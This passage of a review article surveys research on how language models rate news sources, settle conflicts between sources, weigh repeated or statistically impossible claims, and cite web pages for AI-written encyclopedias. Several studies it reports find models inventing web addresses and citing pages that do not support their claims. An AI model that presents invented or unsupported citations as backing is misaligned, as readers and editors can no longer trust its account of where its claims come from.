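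Neves and colleagues favour the explanation that models' default lean comes from agreeing with experts whom conservatives distrust, rather than from bias. In their American sample, the experts' ratings correlated at 0.72 with Democrats' trust in the same outlets and at −0.47 with Republicans', so a model that copied the experts perfectly would look left-wing to a Republican. But this can't explain Yang and Menczer's result, because they measured how far the models departed from the experts. Loru and colleagues likewise found that models wrongly rejected reliable right-leaning outlets more often than other reliable outlets. They attribute this to the training data, in which right-wing vocabulary often appears alongside misinformation.

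### Memory or judgment?

Media Bias/Fact Check publishes its ratings on the web, where AI companies gather training text, so a model that matches the ratings may be reproducing them from its training data. Neves and colleagues looked for signs of this in the models' written explanations. Mentions of Media Bias/Fact Check or another rating source used in the study appeared in 1.8% of gpt-oss-120b's explanations, four times in total in Llama's, and never in those of Mixtral, the third model. These mentions show that two of the models have learned about the raters, but not how often they rely on them, because a model can repeat a rating without naming its source.

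An expert rating that an AI author remembers is still useful while it stays current. An outdated rating would have misled an AI about CNET after 2022, and an AI has no rating to remember for a site that experts haven't rated.

Eldifrawi and colleagues hid the publisher's name from Llama 3.3 to test how well it could judge a site without relying on what it remembered about the publisher. Their system uses the model to read a site's articles and check each for false claims, political bias, propaganda and a misleading headline. It checks the articles' claims against Google search results. Newer articles count for more, so an article from *k* years before the site's latest one gets a weight of 1/(*k* + 1). A decision tree, which works like a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, then turns the weighted totals into a rating of low, medium or high.

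The system correctly rated 55 (92%) of the same 60 sites that GPT-5.5 had rated. All the articles appeared after Llama 3.3's release, half of the sites were also new, and Llama couldn't guess the publisher from the text. The share of factual articles contributed most to the ratings, while page design contributed nothing.

So a model can find evidence of a site's reliability in its articles. But the gap between 92% and 56% overstates how much reading them helps. The decision tree had learned Media Bias/Fact Check's rating thresholds from 240 other sites, while GPT-5.5 had no such examples. The Google searches might also have revealed who the publisher was, or someone's opinion of it.

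Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, kept the article the same and changed the publisher. They showed pictures of news pages to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that can read images, and asked whether the page came from a credible source. With The New York Times at the top, the odds were more than 500 to one in favour of "yes". With the National Enquirer above the same article, they were about 100 to one in favour of "no". The model's ranking of the eight outlets had a correlation of 0.88 with expert ratings, but with so few outlets the true figure could be anywhere from 0.26 to 1. The odds for the Daily Mail were about four to one in favour of "yes", despite its low expert rating.

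The model was right to consider the source's name, since the question was about the source. But when Liao and Cao also varied the article, giving the same facts with either good sourcing or warning signs, the name had about 1.8 times as much influence as the content. This is more worrying because a respected name could get a badly sourced article accepted.

Models' judgments can also be biased when the source's name is hidden. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) tested models on the text of real articles. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 wrongly doubted celebrity news more often than hard news, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash made few mistakes on either.

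Research papers pose a similar problem. Langfeldt, Aksnes and Karlstrøm (2026), in *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores*, compared models' scores for 58 journal articles with scores from a university department. The match was moderate whether the model read the whole article or only its title and abstract, so they call the score "a guess rather than an evaluation". Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, studied 99,277 articles and found that in many fields, ChatGPT's scores rose more than experts' scores did with the length and complexity of the abstract. They didn't test whether the writing caused the higher scores. If it did, an AI author choosing between two trials of a drug might prefer the one whose abstract is harder to read.

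### A site's score and a single claim

Even if a model's ratings matched the experts' perfectly, they would apply to whole sites, not to individual claims. NewsGuard, for example, scores sites from 0 to 100 and calls those with at least 60 reliable. *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* lists its nine criteria. Four of them concern disclosure of who owns the site, who runs it, who wrote the articles, and which parts are advertising. These are sensible requirements, but a newspaper could meet all nine criteria and still print the wrong population for Tarnbridge.

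An average also hides differences between subjects. Suppose a newspaper makes 900 claims about politics, of which 99% are right, and 100 about medicine, of which 70% are right. Overall it is right 96% of the time, but an author who cites one of its medical claims has a 30% chance of repeating an error.

A single article is a poor guide to a site's reliability. Experts gave Fox News a low credibility rating, but Eldifrawi and colleagues' system rated it highly credible because the data held only one Fox article, which was factual and neutral. The system made no such mistakes on sites with eight or more articles. But the site's low rating would have misled an author deciding whether to cite that article.

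*NewsBench* (2026) shows the same gap in models' finished answers. It scored four models' answers to 3,135 prompts for source quality and false claims. GPT-5.5 had a lower average source score than Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, yet only 8.9% of its answers contained a false claim, compared with 41.1% of Claude's and 24.6% of Gemini's. Claude's answers contained more claims than Gemini's, which gave it more chances to be wrong, but a larger share of its claims were also false. Four models are too few to establish how source scores relate to accuracy in general, but these results do show that an AI encyclopedia can't prove its articles accurate by pointing to its sources' average rating.

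## Which source does a model believe when sources disagree?

When asked, a model may rate a census office as more reliable than a tourist board, but still copy the tourist board's number into an article. To find out which source a model follows, researchers create *source conflicts*, in which two or more documents give incompatible answers. They change one thing about the documents, such as the name at the top, and see whether the model's answer changes.

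### What makes a text convincing?

Early experiments left out the sources' names. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected yes-or-no questions on which web pages disagree, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. They searched for real pages on each side, extracted the most relevant passage from each page, and gave a model one passage for "yes" and one for "no". The model had to answer from those two passages alone.

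A passage's *win rate* is the share of such contests in which the model's answer agrees with it. If a "yes" passage is paired with five different "no" passages, once in each order, and the model answers "yes" in seven of the ten contests, the passage's win rate is 70%.

Passages that closely matched the question tended to win with every model except GPT-4. Wan and colleagues then tested edits to the passages. Adding a line at the top saying that the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective either made no difference or lowered it. People do consider references and tone when they judge credibility, so Wan and colleagues conclude that models and people find different texts convincing. But a language model had added the references, so they were no evidence that the passage was true, and the models were arguably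 right to ignore them.

When Wan and colleagues asked models to rate how convincing each passage was, from 1 to 5, the ratings barely tracked the win rates.

The models never saw a web address or a date, so this work could show how they treat a text but not how they treat its source. It also compared only two passages at a time, while a real search returns many pages. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, kept the addresses hidden but collected about nine passages for each of 1,635 questions. In one test, four models saw only passages that opposed their initial answer. Different passages changed 62.9% to 67.6% of the answers, depending on the model, while paraphrases of a single passage changed 69.8% to 76.5%. However, when an answer did change, it took about two paraphrases on average, but only about one and a half different passages.

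Naphade also asked Llama 3.1 70B which passage had mattered most to its answer, then removed the passages one at a time to check. The model named the right one 26% of the time, compared with about 11% for picking at random from the nine passages. Its account was too unreliable to explain why an encyclopedia contains one figure instead of another.

### Adding the sources' names

In January 2026, Schuster and colleagues added the sources back and tested 13 *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. They invented people, buildings, companies and events so that no model could know the answers from training. They then changed one detail at a time to make 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts. For example, one table might give a woman called Sarah Kim one nationality, while a second table gives her another. The model had to pick one.

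The sources were invented too, so no real newspaper's reputation could affect the result. They were newspapers, private individuals, government agencies such as a town's civil registry, and social media users with names like @GrantedMortal7505.

Models have habits that have nothing to do with sources, such as preferring whichever answer comes first. Schuster and colleagues therefore asked each question with and without the sources' names and measured the difference:

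preference = P(A | sources named) − P(A | sources not named)

P(A) is the probability that the model gives to answer A. Suppose P(A) is 55% when neither table has a source, and rises to 80% when the researchers attribute A's table to the civil registry and B's to a social media user. The model's preference for the registry is then 25 percentage points. The researchers showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

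All 13 models preferred a fact with any named source to a fact without one. When both facts had sources, the models overall ranked government first, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users nearly equally. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both government and newspapers above both private individuals and social media users.

Among sources of the same kind, models favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers. This preference is doubtful in an AI author, since a large following is weak evidence that a source is right about a town's population. Most models also slightly favoured newspapers from the same place as the subject, so they would give Tarnbridge's weekly paper slightly more weight.

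An encyclopedist faced with two conflicting tables and no sources would refuse to choose. In a further test, Schuster and colleagues gave the models the option "Can't be answered". Eight of the 13 gave it a probability below 10%, even when neither table had a source. Only Qwen2.5-32B gave it more than 50%.

### The same claim twice

The models' preference for government sources was easy to reverse. Schuster and colleagues set one government table against a social media claim, strengthened the claim in three ways, and measured how far each change moved the models' preference.

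| What supports the social media claim | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with their own copy of the table | 33.90 points |
| One user, whose table appears twice | 30.04 points |
| Two users, named together above a single table | 6.17 points |

In the first two cases, every model switched to the social media claim. In the third, the models stayed with the government.

When the table appeared only once, adding a second user had little effect, but a second copy from the same user had nearly the full effect. The models responded mainly to how often the text appeared, and hardly at all to how many people supported it. Propagandists could easily mislead an AI author that responds this way by posting the same story many times.

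Other models respond to repetition differently. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, showed four small models a simulated news feed that repeated some claims. Gemma 3 4B rated the repeated claims as more true. Qwen2.5-7B rated them higher on every quality, including truth. Llama 3.1 8B rated them slightly more true but lower on other qualities. GPT-5-nano did not rate them as more true and was mildly sceptical of them. So a developer has to test the specific model that will write the encyclopedia.

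### What models say and what they do

Schuster and colleagues also asked the models outright which of two sources was more credible, with no facts attached. They tested 13 models on 15 contrasts between kinds of source, such as newspapers against individuals, for a total of 195 cases. In 139 cases, the model's stated preference was for the same kind of source it favored when answering questions, but was stronger. In 38, the model significantly preferred one kind of source when answering questions and the other kind when asked about credibility.

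Those 38 cases tend to involve models that had behaved unusually. For example, only Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B favoured younger people over older ones when resolving conflicts, but both favoured older people when asked directly. Asking therefore makes models look more alike than they are. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement among the models' rankings was 0.59 based on their choices and 0.77 based on their answers. Direct ratings like those in the previous section are a fair guide to which sources a model favours, but they tend to overstate how strongly it favours them.

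*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* describes a similar comparison with real names. Khan and colleagues gave 12 models two versions of a news story or research paper that meant the same thing, attributed them to different outlets or journals, and asked which was better. How closely these choices matched the models' stated rankings varied widely. GPT-4.1 Mini, for instance, seemed to prefer news sources with fewer followers when asked directly, but gave more weight to those with more followers when choosing between stories.

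In the same experiments, models used the New England Journal of Medicine's name roughly as a sensible editor would. They chose a paper attributed to the journal 96% of the time when the subject was medicine and 19% of the time when it was computer vision.

### Impossible statistics

A source's name is only indirect evidence that its claim is right. Sometimes the text itself contains evidence that something is wrong, and *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) tested whether six models would use that evidence. Each model read invented workplace chats in which four sources estimate the same number, then gave its own best estimate. The number was how many customers a company retains, how much revenue an advertising campaign brings in, or how common a disease is in a county.

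In one chat, an analyst estimates that a company retains 49% of its customers, based on 18 months of sales data covering 2,400 accounts. The analyst's 95% confidence interval is 46% to 52% in the valid version and 48.97% to 49.03% in the impossible one. With 2,400 accounts, chance alone makes the estimate uncertain by about two percentage points either way. An interval as narrow as the second would require more than ten million accounts.

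The other two subjects had subtler flaws. The advertising analyst compared 14 regions, seven with the campaign and seven without. There are only 3,432 ways to split 14 regions in half, so the smallest *p*-value the analyst's test can produce is 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. (A *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the campaign had no effect.) The analyst reported a *p*-value about a tenth of that minimum. The disease analyst reported a correlation of 0.97 between two measurements that are too noisy for their correlation to exceed about 0.75.

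Pradhan and Goley measured the analyst's pull on the model with an influence index:

index = (*y* − *c*) / (*a* − *c*)

*y* is the model's estimate, *a* is the analyst's, and *c* is the average of the other three. An index of 0 means the model ignored the analyst, and 1 means it ignored everyone else. Suppose the other sources put customer retention at 85%, 82% and 80%, so that *c* is 82.3%. A model that averaged all four would answer 74%, which gives an index of 0.25. In a case with a similar average, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in its reasoning that the analyst's interval seemed unrealistically precise, but it gave the analyst significant weight anyway. It estimated 52% to 55%, which gives an index between 0.82 and 0.91.

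The table shows how often each model named the specific flaw when it saw only the analyst's claim. It also shows the analyst's influence when the other three sources all disagreed.

| Model | Flaw named: retention | Flaw named: advertising | Flaw named: disease | Index, impossible figures | Index, valid figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 15% | 96% | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 7% | 97% | 0.64 | 0.72 |
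| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 0% | 84% | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Qwen 32B | 95% | 1% | 93% | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 97% | 0% | 75% | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 23% | 20% | 0.48 | 0.58 |

All six models nearly always caught the narrow interval. Hardly any caught the advertising flaw, and GPT-5.4 usually missed the one about disease.

Most of the analyst's extra influence came from describing a sound method, which is reasonable. Adding valid statistics increased it further. Impossible statistics should have added nothing, but they produced about 74% of the increase that valid ones did. Models were better at judging methods than statistics. An analyst who described a technical procedure that didn't suit the problem had hardly more influence than one who made a bare claim.

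The 74% figure combines three subjects with different results. On advertising, most models couldn't spot the flaw even in isolation, so they had no knowledge to apply. On customer retention, some models seem to have applied what they knew. Pradhan and Goley also calculated the analyst's share of all four sources' influence, averaged over chats with different amounts of agreement. For Opus 4.5, that share was 60% both with impossible statistics and with no statistics. It was 44% in both cases for Sonnet 4.5, and 46% and 45% for GPT-5.4. The impossible interval barely raised the analyst's influence on these three models, but it didn't lower it either.

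The gap between detecting a flaw and acting on it was clearest for disease. Five of the six models usually found the flaw when given the claim alone, yet in the group chats the analyst influenced all six more when citing the impossible correlation than when citing the valid one. A correlation of 0.97 would be stronger evidence than one of 0.71 if it were real, so the models seem to have accepted the number without question.

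A precise number might pull a model's estimate towards it even if the model doesn't trust the source, so Pradhan and Goley also asked which source the model would rely on most, without requesting an estimate. Depending on the model, it chose the analyst with the impossible figures 76% to 100% of the time, compared with 7% to 36% for an analyst who made a bare claim.

They also trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of two of the models, Qwen and OLMo. When the claim appeared alone, a classifier could usually tell valid figures from impossible ones. The average score was 0.87 for Qwen and 0.88 for OLMo, where 0.5 is chance. With four sources in the chat, the scores fell to 0.52 and 0.56. The models' internal activity apparently no longer reflected whether the numbers made sense, though the classifiers might have missed a more complicated signal.

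### Recognising the better record without using it

Spotting an impossible correlation takes some knowledge of statistics. Zhang, Jiang and Lu removed that difficulty in *What Counts as Evidence?* (October 2026) by telling models how often each source had been right before.

In a typical scenario, two observers disagree about whether a reference binder is in the upper or lower cabinet. In eight earlier cases that someone checked, one observer was right seven times and the other four times. The researchers asked a model which observer had the better record and, in a separate conversation, which location had more support. Then they swapped the two records and changed nothing else.

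If the records are a fair guide and exactly one observer is right, the first observer, who has the better record, is seven times as likely to be right as the second. The probability that the first is right and the second wrong is 7/8 × 4/8, or 28/64, and the probability of the reverse is 1/8 × 4/8, or 4/64. If the records were swapped, a model that always followed the better one would always change its answer, an effect of 100 percentage points, while a model that ignored the records would show an effect of zero.

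| Model | Named the better record | Effect of swapping the records |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 points |

In the study's 300 most tightly controlled scenarios, these seven of the 13 models tested were almost equally good at naming the source with the better record. They differed as much as possible in whether that record affected their answers.

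A small effect isn't always a mistake. Each scenario also includes a trusted record of where the binder was earlier in the day, and the observers' evidence only partly identifies the binder. A cautious reader might stick with the earlier record whatever the observers said, so Zhang and colleagues don't count either answer as correct. This is a weak defence of Qwen3.5-27B, because in a related test, changing which report came first in the text moved its choices by 43.7 points, and the order of the reports shouldn't affect where a reader thinks the binder is.

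The recognition scores also overstate how well some models recognize reliability. When each observer had been right seven times out of eight, GPT-5.4 chose the "equal" option only 4.3% of the time, and Qwen3.5-27B never chose it.

GPT-5.4 did respond strongly when a second report rested on its own evidence instead of sharing the first report's. This moved its choices by 75.0 points, while repeating a report moved them by 2.7. The same repetition moved Claude Opus 4.7 by 17.3 points and GPT-6 Sol by 23.0 in the opposite direction, apparently away from the repeated claim. These results differ greatly from those of Schuster and colleagues, in which a second copy was enough to change every model's preference. The newer models may be better at handling repetition, or it may help that Zhang and colleagues' scenarios state which evidence each report came from.

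*When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) reports that when written summaries, numerical data and forecasts from outside tools conflicted, models followed the most recent evidence more consistently than explicit information about reliability. This supports the finding that models underuse the information they have about reliability.

*The SMeL Test* (2025) suggests that models may learn to tell good sources from bad ones mainly by their style, because developers train them on enormous amounts of text without labels showing where each document came from. This would explain why models give more weight to a well-described method than to sound numbers. Larger size, more reasoning and better later training all seemed to help in this test, but every model still made many mistakes.

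### Can instructions or training close the gap?

The easiest remedy is to instruct the model. Schuster and colleagues told their models to work out which sources supported each answer, assess the credibility of those sources, and ignore simple repetition. This weakened the effect of repetition, but usually not enough to restore the original order of sources. Khan and colleagues had even less success with the opposite instruction, to disregard the source. Their models behaved largely as before.

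Pradhan and Goley tried three instructions of increasing detail. Telling models to think critically changed almost nothing. Telling them to verify that each source's statistics were consistent made all six models less influenced by impossible figures, but also less influenced by valid ones. The third instruction listed the exact checks needed, such as whether a confidence interval was too narrow. It was deliberately unrealistic, because whoever writes such a list has to know the flaw in advance.

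With the checklist, the analyst's index under Opus 4.5 fell from 0.67 to 0.28 for impossible figures, but also from 0.68 to 0.50 for valid ones. Under Sonnet 4.5, it fell from 0.64 to 0.19 for impossible figures and from 0.72 to 0.42 for valid ones. The loss of trust in valid evidence fits how the models behaved when reviewing a claim alone. When told to review the statistics, all six criticised every claim, including the valid ones. Asking a model to look for faults makes it more critical generally, and it can raise doubts without doing the calculation that would show whether they are justified.

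Pradhan and Goley conclude that prompting produces blanket scepticism instead of discernment, but their results are a little more encouraging. With the checklist, the gap between the index for valid figures and the index for impossible ones widened in all six models, from 0.01 to 0.22 for Opus 4.5 and from 0.10 to 0.28 for GPT-5.4. In Qwen and OLMo, however, the analyst's influence rose for valid figures and, undesirably, for impossible ones too.

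Zhang and colleagues got a larger effect from instructions in two of the three Qwen models they tried. Just before the final question, they added a passage that repeated the relevant facts, including each source's record. Across all 500 scenarios, this raised the effect of swapping the records from 1.0 to 25.6 points for Qwen3.5-27B and from 4.6 to 13.6 points for Qwen3.6-27B. Arranging the same facts by source in a ledger made little further difference. Adding a rule to the ledger produced the biggest gain, raising the effect to 64.4 and 65.0 points respectively. Under this rule, the model was to consider each source's record, the quality and independence of the evidence, and the time of events, and not to count repeated reports of the same evidence as confirmation.

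The added length didn't cause the change, because an equally long but irrelevant passage left the effect below one point. The models also still used decisive evidence correctly. Under every version of the instructions, they were right every time the scenario included a trusted check of the answer. But the records never affected more than 0.6% of the smaller Qwen3.5-9B's choices, whatever the researchers added.

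This rule probably worked better than Pradhan and Goley's checklist because the model only had to give weight to records that were already in the text, whereas the checklist required it to do a calculation for each source and then act on the result. An AI author will seldom find a record that a newspaper was right in seven of its last eight reports, so somebody would have to compile such records before the rule could help.

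**Training against repetition.** Schuster and colleagues also changed a model itself. They made a copy of Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models in their study, and trained it to behave as the original did before anyone repeated anything. The training minimised this quantity:

loss = 0.2 × *D*(original, copy without repetition) + 0.8 × *D*(original, copy with repetition)

*D* measures how far apart two sets of answer probabilities are. In both terms, the original model receives each table once. The first term keeps the copy close to the original in ordinary cases, and the second penalises the copy for changing its answer when one of the tables appears twice.

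When the researchers combined this training with an instruction to consider credibility, the shift caused by repetition fell from 45.9 points to 9.55 in choices between a government source and an unnamed one. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. The training examples included only newspapers and private individuals as sources, so the model had evidently learned something about repetition that applied to other kinds of sources too.

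The training may have a drawback, because afterward the model also treated two users with separate tables more like two users named above a single table, an arrangement the untrained models had given little weight. That is right if one user copied the other, but an AI author that had learned to discount agreement between independent sources would make a different mistake. Schuster and colleagues didn't test pairs of sources that the text identified as independent.

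### From experiments to encyclopedias

In these experiments, the researchers change one feature and keep almost everything else the same, so when the answer changes, they know why. An audit of Grokipedia's footnotes can't separate the causes like this. The experiments differ in what they tell the model about a source. Schuster and colleagues give only its type, Pradhan and Goley its method and figures, and Zhang and colleagues its past record. A model could do well on one experiment and badly on another, as GPT-5.4 did when it largely ignored past records but responded strongly to independent evidence.

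Controlled experiments are less realistic. Invented sources have no history, so a model can't use anything it knows about a particular newspaper. Schuster and colleagues' models saw facts in bare tables and answered without writing out any reasoning. Pradhan and Goley's models had to give a colleague a single number in a chat, which is unlike writing reference text. But source names also influence models outside such settings. In the live searches described in Section 4, Song and colleagues found that models usually chose a less suitable result from a preferred site over a better one from an avoided site.

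The age of the models matters too, though newer models don't always make more use of the records. The models in the study by Schuster and colleagues date from 2024 and 2025, and the largest has 72 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. GPT-6 Sol, a much newer model, followed the better record every time. But the newer Qwen3.8-27B used the records even less than Qwen3.5-27B did.

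Most of these tests also make the model choose one answer, while an encyclopedia can give both and name the source of each. Sometimes it doesn't need to, because the sources only seem to disagree. Wan and colleagues ask, for example, whether coral snakes live in Africa. One passage says that Old World coral snakes do, and the other describes where coral snakes live in the south-eastern United States. The passages can both be right, like the two population figures for Tarnbridge. A good author would explain that the name covers different groups of snakes, but in the experiment the model could answer only "yes" or "no".

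## Do the cited pages exist and support the text?

Readers can use an encyclopedia's citations to check its author's choices only if the cited pages exist, are on the right topic, and support the claims. AI systems are now fairly good at citing real pages on the right topic, but much worse at citing pages that support the claims.

Suppose an AI author writes about Tarvexin, the invented migraine drug: "About one in 1,000 people who took Tarvexin in trials had a liver injury, and most recovered within a month." It cites the systematic review. The link works, and the review gives the one-in-1,000 figure but contains nothing about recovery. The AI author may have taken the recovery claim from another paper, or guessed it from what happens with similar drugs. A reader who clicks the link and finds the number in the abstract will probably stop there and believe the whole sentence.

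In November 2025, PolitiFact found that Grokipedia's entry on the "culminating point", an idea from military theory, cited the wrong chapter of Carl von Clausewitz's book. It is easier to notice when a cited source is about a different topic. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* describes machine-translated articles with paragraphs sourced from completely unrelated material.

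### Invented addresses

Walters and Wilder (2023) found that 55% of the references GPT-3.5 wrote from memory were to works that didn't exist, as were 18% of GPT-4's. Access to a search engine ought to solve this problem, because the model can copy the address of a page it has just found. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether it does in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*.

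Researchers collected about 23,000 web addresses that ten search-connected models and agents had cited in answers to research questions, and requested each page. If a page failed to load, they looked for its address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. A saved copy shows that the page once existed and has since gone offline. If the archive had no copy, they counted the address as invented.

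Depending on the system, 5.4% to 18.5% of cited addresses failed to load, and 3.0% to 13.3% seemed never to have existed. If a census page has moved, the author read something real and an editor can link to the archived copy, but if the address was invented, there is no page to recover.

The mix of dead and invented links is also a clue to how a system works. Search engines list some pages that have since disappeared, so a model that copies addresses from search results should cite a few dead ones. But all the broken links from four of OpenAI's search tools appeared to be invented. These tools may have been writing some addresses from memory, although the sample was only 300 to 400 addresses per tool. Of the broken links from OpenAI's research agent, 65% led to pages that had once existed.

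The archive method can err in both directions. The Wayback Machine has missed many pages, so a real page that it never saved and that has since vanished counts as invented. This probably happens most with obscure pages, such as the minutes of Tarnbridge's town council. On the other hand, some websites return a normal-looking page for any address at all, which can make an invented address look real. Rao and colleagues call their figures lower bounds. That seems right for broken links in general, since they left out sites that blocked their software, but gaps in the archive could make the invented share too high. (Academic references cause similar false alarms. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), 8 of 75 references that software had flagged as invented turned out to be real.)

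### Do research agents invent more?

Together, the two deep research agents in the test invented 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for the eight simpler search tools. Rao and colleagues suggest that errors may build up over many rounds of searching and writing.

But Google's agent supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' addresses, so it dominates their average. It invented 13.3% of its addresses, while Google's search tools invented under 5%. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, less than the 5.4% to 8.8% its search tools invented. Because the two companies' results conflict, the test doesn't show that long research leads to invented links. OpenAI may restrict its agent to citing pages it has visited, but outsiders can't confirm this.

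The number of invented links a reader sees also depends on how many links the agent cites. Google's agent cited 113 per question, of which about 15 would be invented at its average rate. OpenAI's agent cited 41, of which one or two would be invented at its average rate.

The results of an audit of one subject may not apply to the rest of an encyclopedia. When Rao and colleagues put questions from 32 fields to three newer models, the share of broken links ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in medicine.

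### A link checker

Broken links are fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues wrote an 83-line program called urlhealth, which requests a page and checks the archive if the page is missing. They let three models use it while answering 435 questions, so the models could replace a bad link and check again. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

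These results make the models look slightly better than they are. The program couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the addresses, often because a site blocked it or required payment. The researchers used a real browser to open 600 unclassified addresses from an earlier run and found that 11% were dead. That rate would add one or two percentage points to each model's total. A separate breakdown lists 1.8% of GPT-5.1's addresses as probably invented, so "below 1%" may be too low for that model.

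A model also has to act on the warnings. The much smaller GPT-5-nano kept proposing addresses that the program had already rejected, for up to 14 rounds, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers still didn't work.

A developer can log the pages an agent retrieves and delete any citation that isn't in the log, without relying on the model's cooperation. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* did this before checking anything else about a report's citations.

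Neither safeguard helps ensure that a cited page supports the text. If an AI author replaces a dead link with a live page on the same subject, the new citation passes even if the page doesn't contain the claim. This could be worse than leaving the dead link, because readers can at least see that a dead link is a problem.

### Does the page support the claim?

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, May 2026) tested whether the pages cited by 14 models existed, were on topic and supported the text. Each model worked as a research agent and wrote reports with citations. A program matched sentences to citations and downloaded the cited pages. A *model judge*, a language model that grades other text, then decided whether each page was on topic and whether it supported the sentence.

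| Model (results from May 2026) | Link works | On the topic | Supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

For all 11 leading models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. Newer models weren't reliably better, since Claude Opus 4.6 did much worse than Opus 4.5. For three freely downloadable models, the cited pages supported between 24% and 51% of the claims, and most of these models' attempts didn't produce a report with citations.

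Onweller and colleagues call the last test a "fact check" and its results "factual accuracy", which is misleading. The judge compared each sentence with the cited page and failed it if the page contradicted it or didn't mention it, or if the judge was unsure. The sentence about Tarvexin would fail even if most patients do recover within a month. GPT-5.4's score of 47.7% therefore doesn't mean half of what it wrote was false.

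Several features of the method probably make the scores too low:

- For the topic test, the researchers cut each page to 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words. They don't say whether the judge saw the full page when it checked support. If it didn't, a claim supported further down the page would fail.
- When a citation came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to all the preceding sentences that had no citation, including any that the model hadn't meant to attribute to that page.
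- The program tested each citation separately. If a sentence took one fact from the census and another from a railway history, and cited both, neither page would support the whole sentence.

The judge could err in either direction. The researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand to calibrate it, but didn't publish how often they agreed with it. The paper describes 130 research questions, but every model's success rate is a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests each model answered only about 30.

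Other tests give better but still far from perfect results. DeepResearch Bench, from which some of the questions came, measured citation accuracy of 78% to 94% for research agents in 2025. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) had a model judge score 761,495 citations from ten search-connected models on how faithfully each sentence reflected the cited page. In these results, also from May, 30.6% of citations failed, with rates from 12.3% to 44.9% depending on the model. The more faithful models tended to cite less suitable sites. Few pages supported a sentence only partly. The researchers could download only 58% of the pages, so the true failure rate might be different.

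### More searching, less support

Onweller and colleagues also limited how many tool calls, such as searches, two of the models could make for each report.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: claims supported | Claude Opus 4.6: claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

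Meanwhile, at least 92% of links worked and at least 92% of pages were on topic at every limit. Onweller and colleagues think the models mix up which fact came from which page when they have more pages to keep track of.

That is plausible, but the scoring could explain part of the fall. After two searches, an agent can do little more than restate a page or two, but after a hundred it can write sentences that combine several pages. The program would fail these sentences even if each part was right. The last drop for GPT-5.4 also looks odd, because the same model scored 47.7% in the main test, where the leading models made between 73 and 211 tool calls.

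Seo and colleagues found a trend in the other direction. As the number of citations in an answer rose, the share that misrepresented the cited page fell from 35% to 28%. An answer can have many citations after few searches, so the two results don't strictly conflict. It is too early to conclude that an AI encyclopedia should search less, since an agent limited to two searches would have little chance of finding Tarnbridge's census table.

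### Where the mistakes enter

Section 1 described how often components of three research systems made mistakes. The same study, *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (August 2026), also traces citation errors in the final reports to the components that caused them, showing which mistakes reached readers.

The researchers distinguish four kinds of error. Suppose the orchestrator, which assembles the final report, receives notes about Tarnbridge. The notes cite the census for the population and a railway history for the date the station opened, and they add, without a citation, that the town is popular with commuters. The orchestrator could then go wrong in these ways:

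- It writes that the population is growing, which isn't in the notes.
- It repeats the remark about commuters, which has no source.
- It gives the population and leaves out the citation.
- It gives the population and the station's date in one sentence, but cites only the census.

To find the source of an error, the method starts from a badly cited sentence in the report and compares it with what the orchestrator received. If the orchestrator introduced the error, the search stops. Otherwise, it moves back to the component that wrote the relevant note, and so on.

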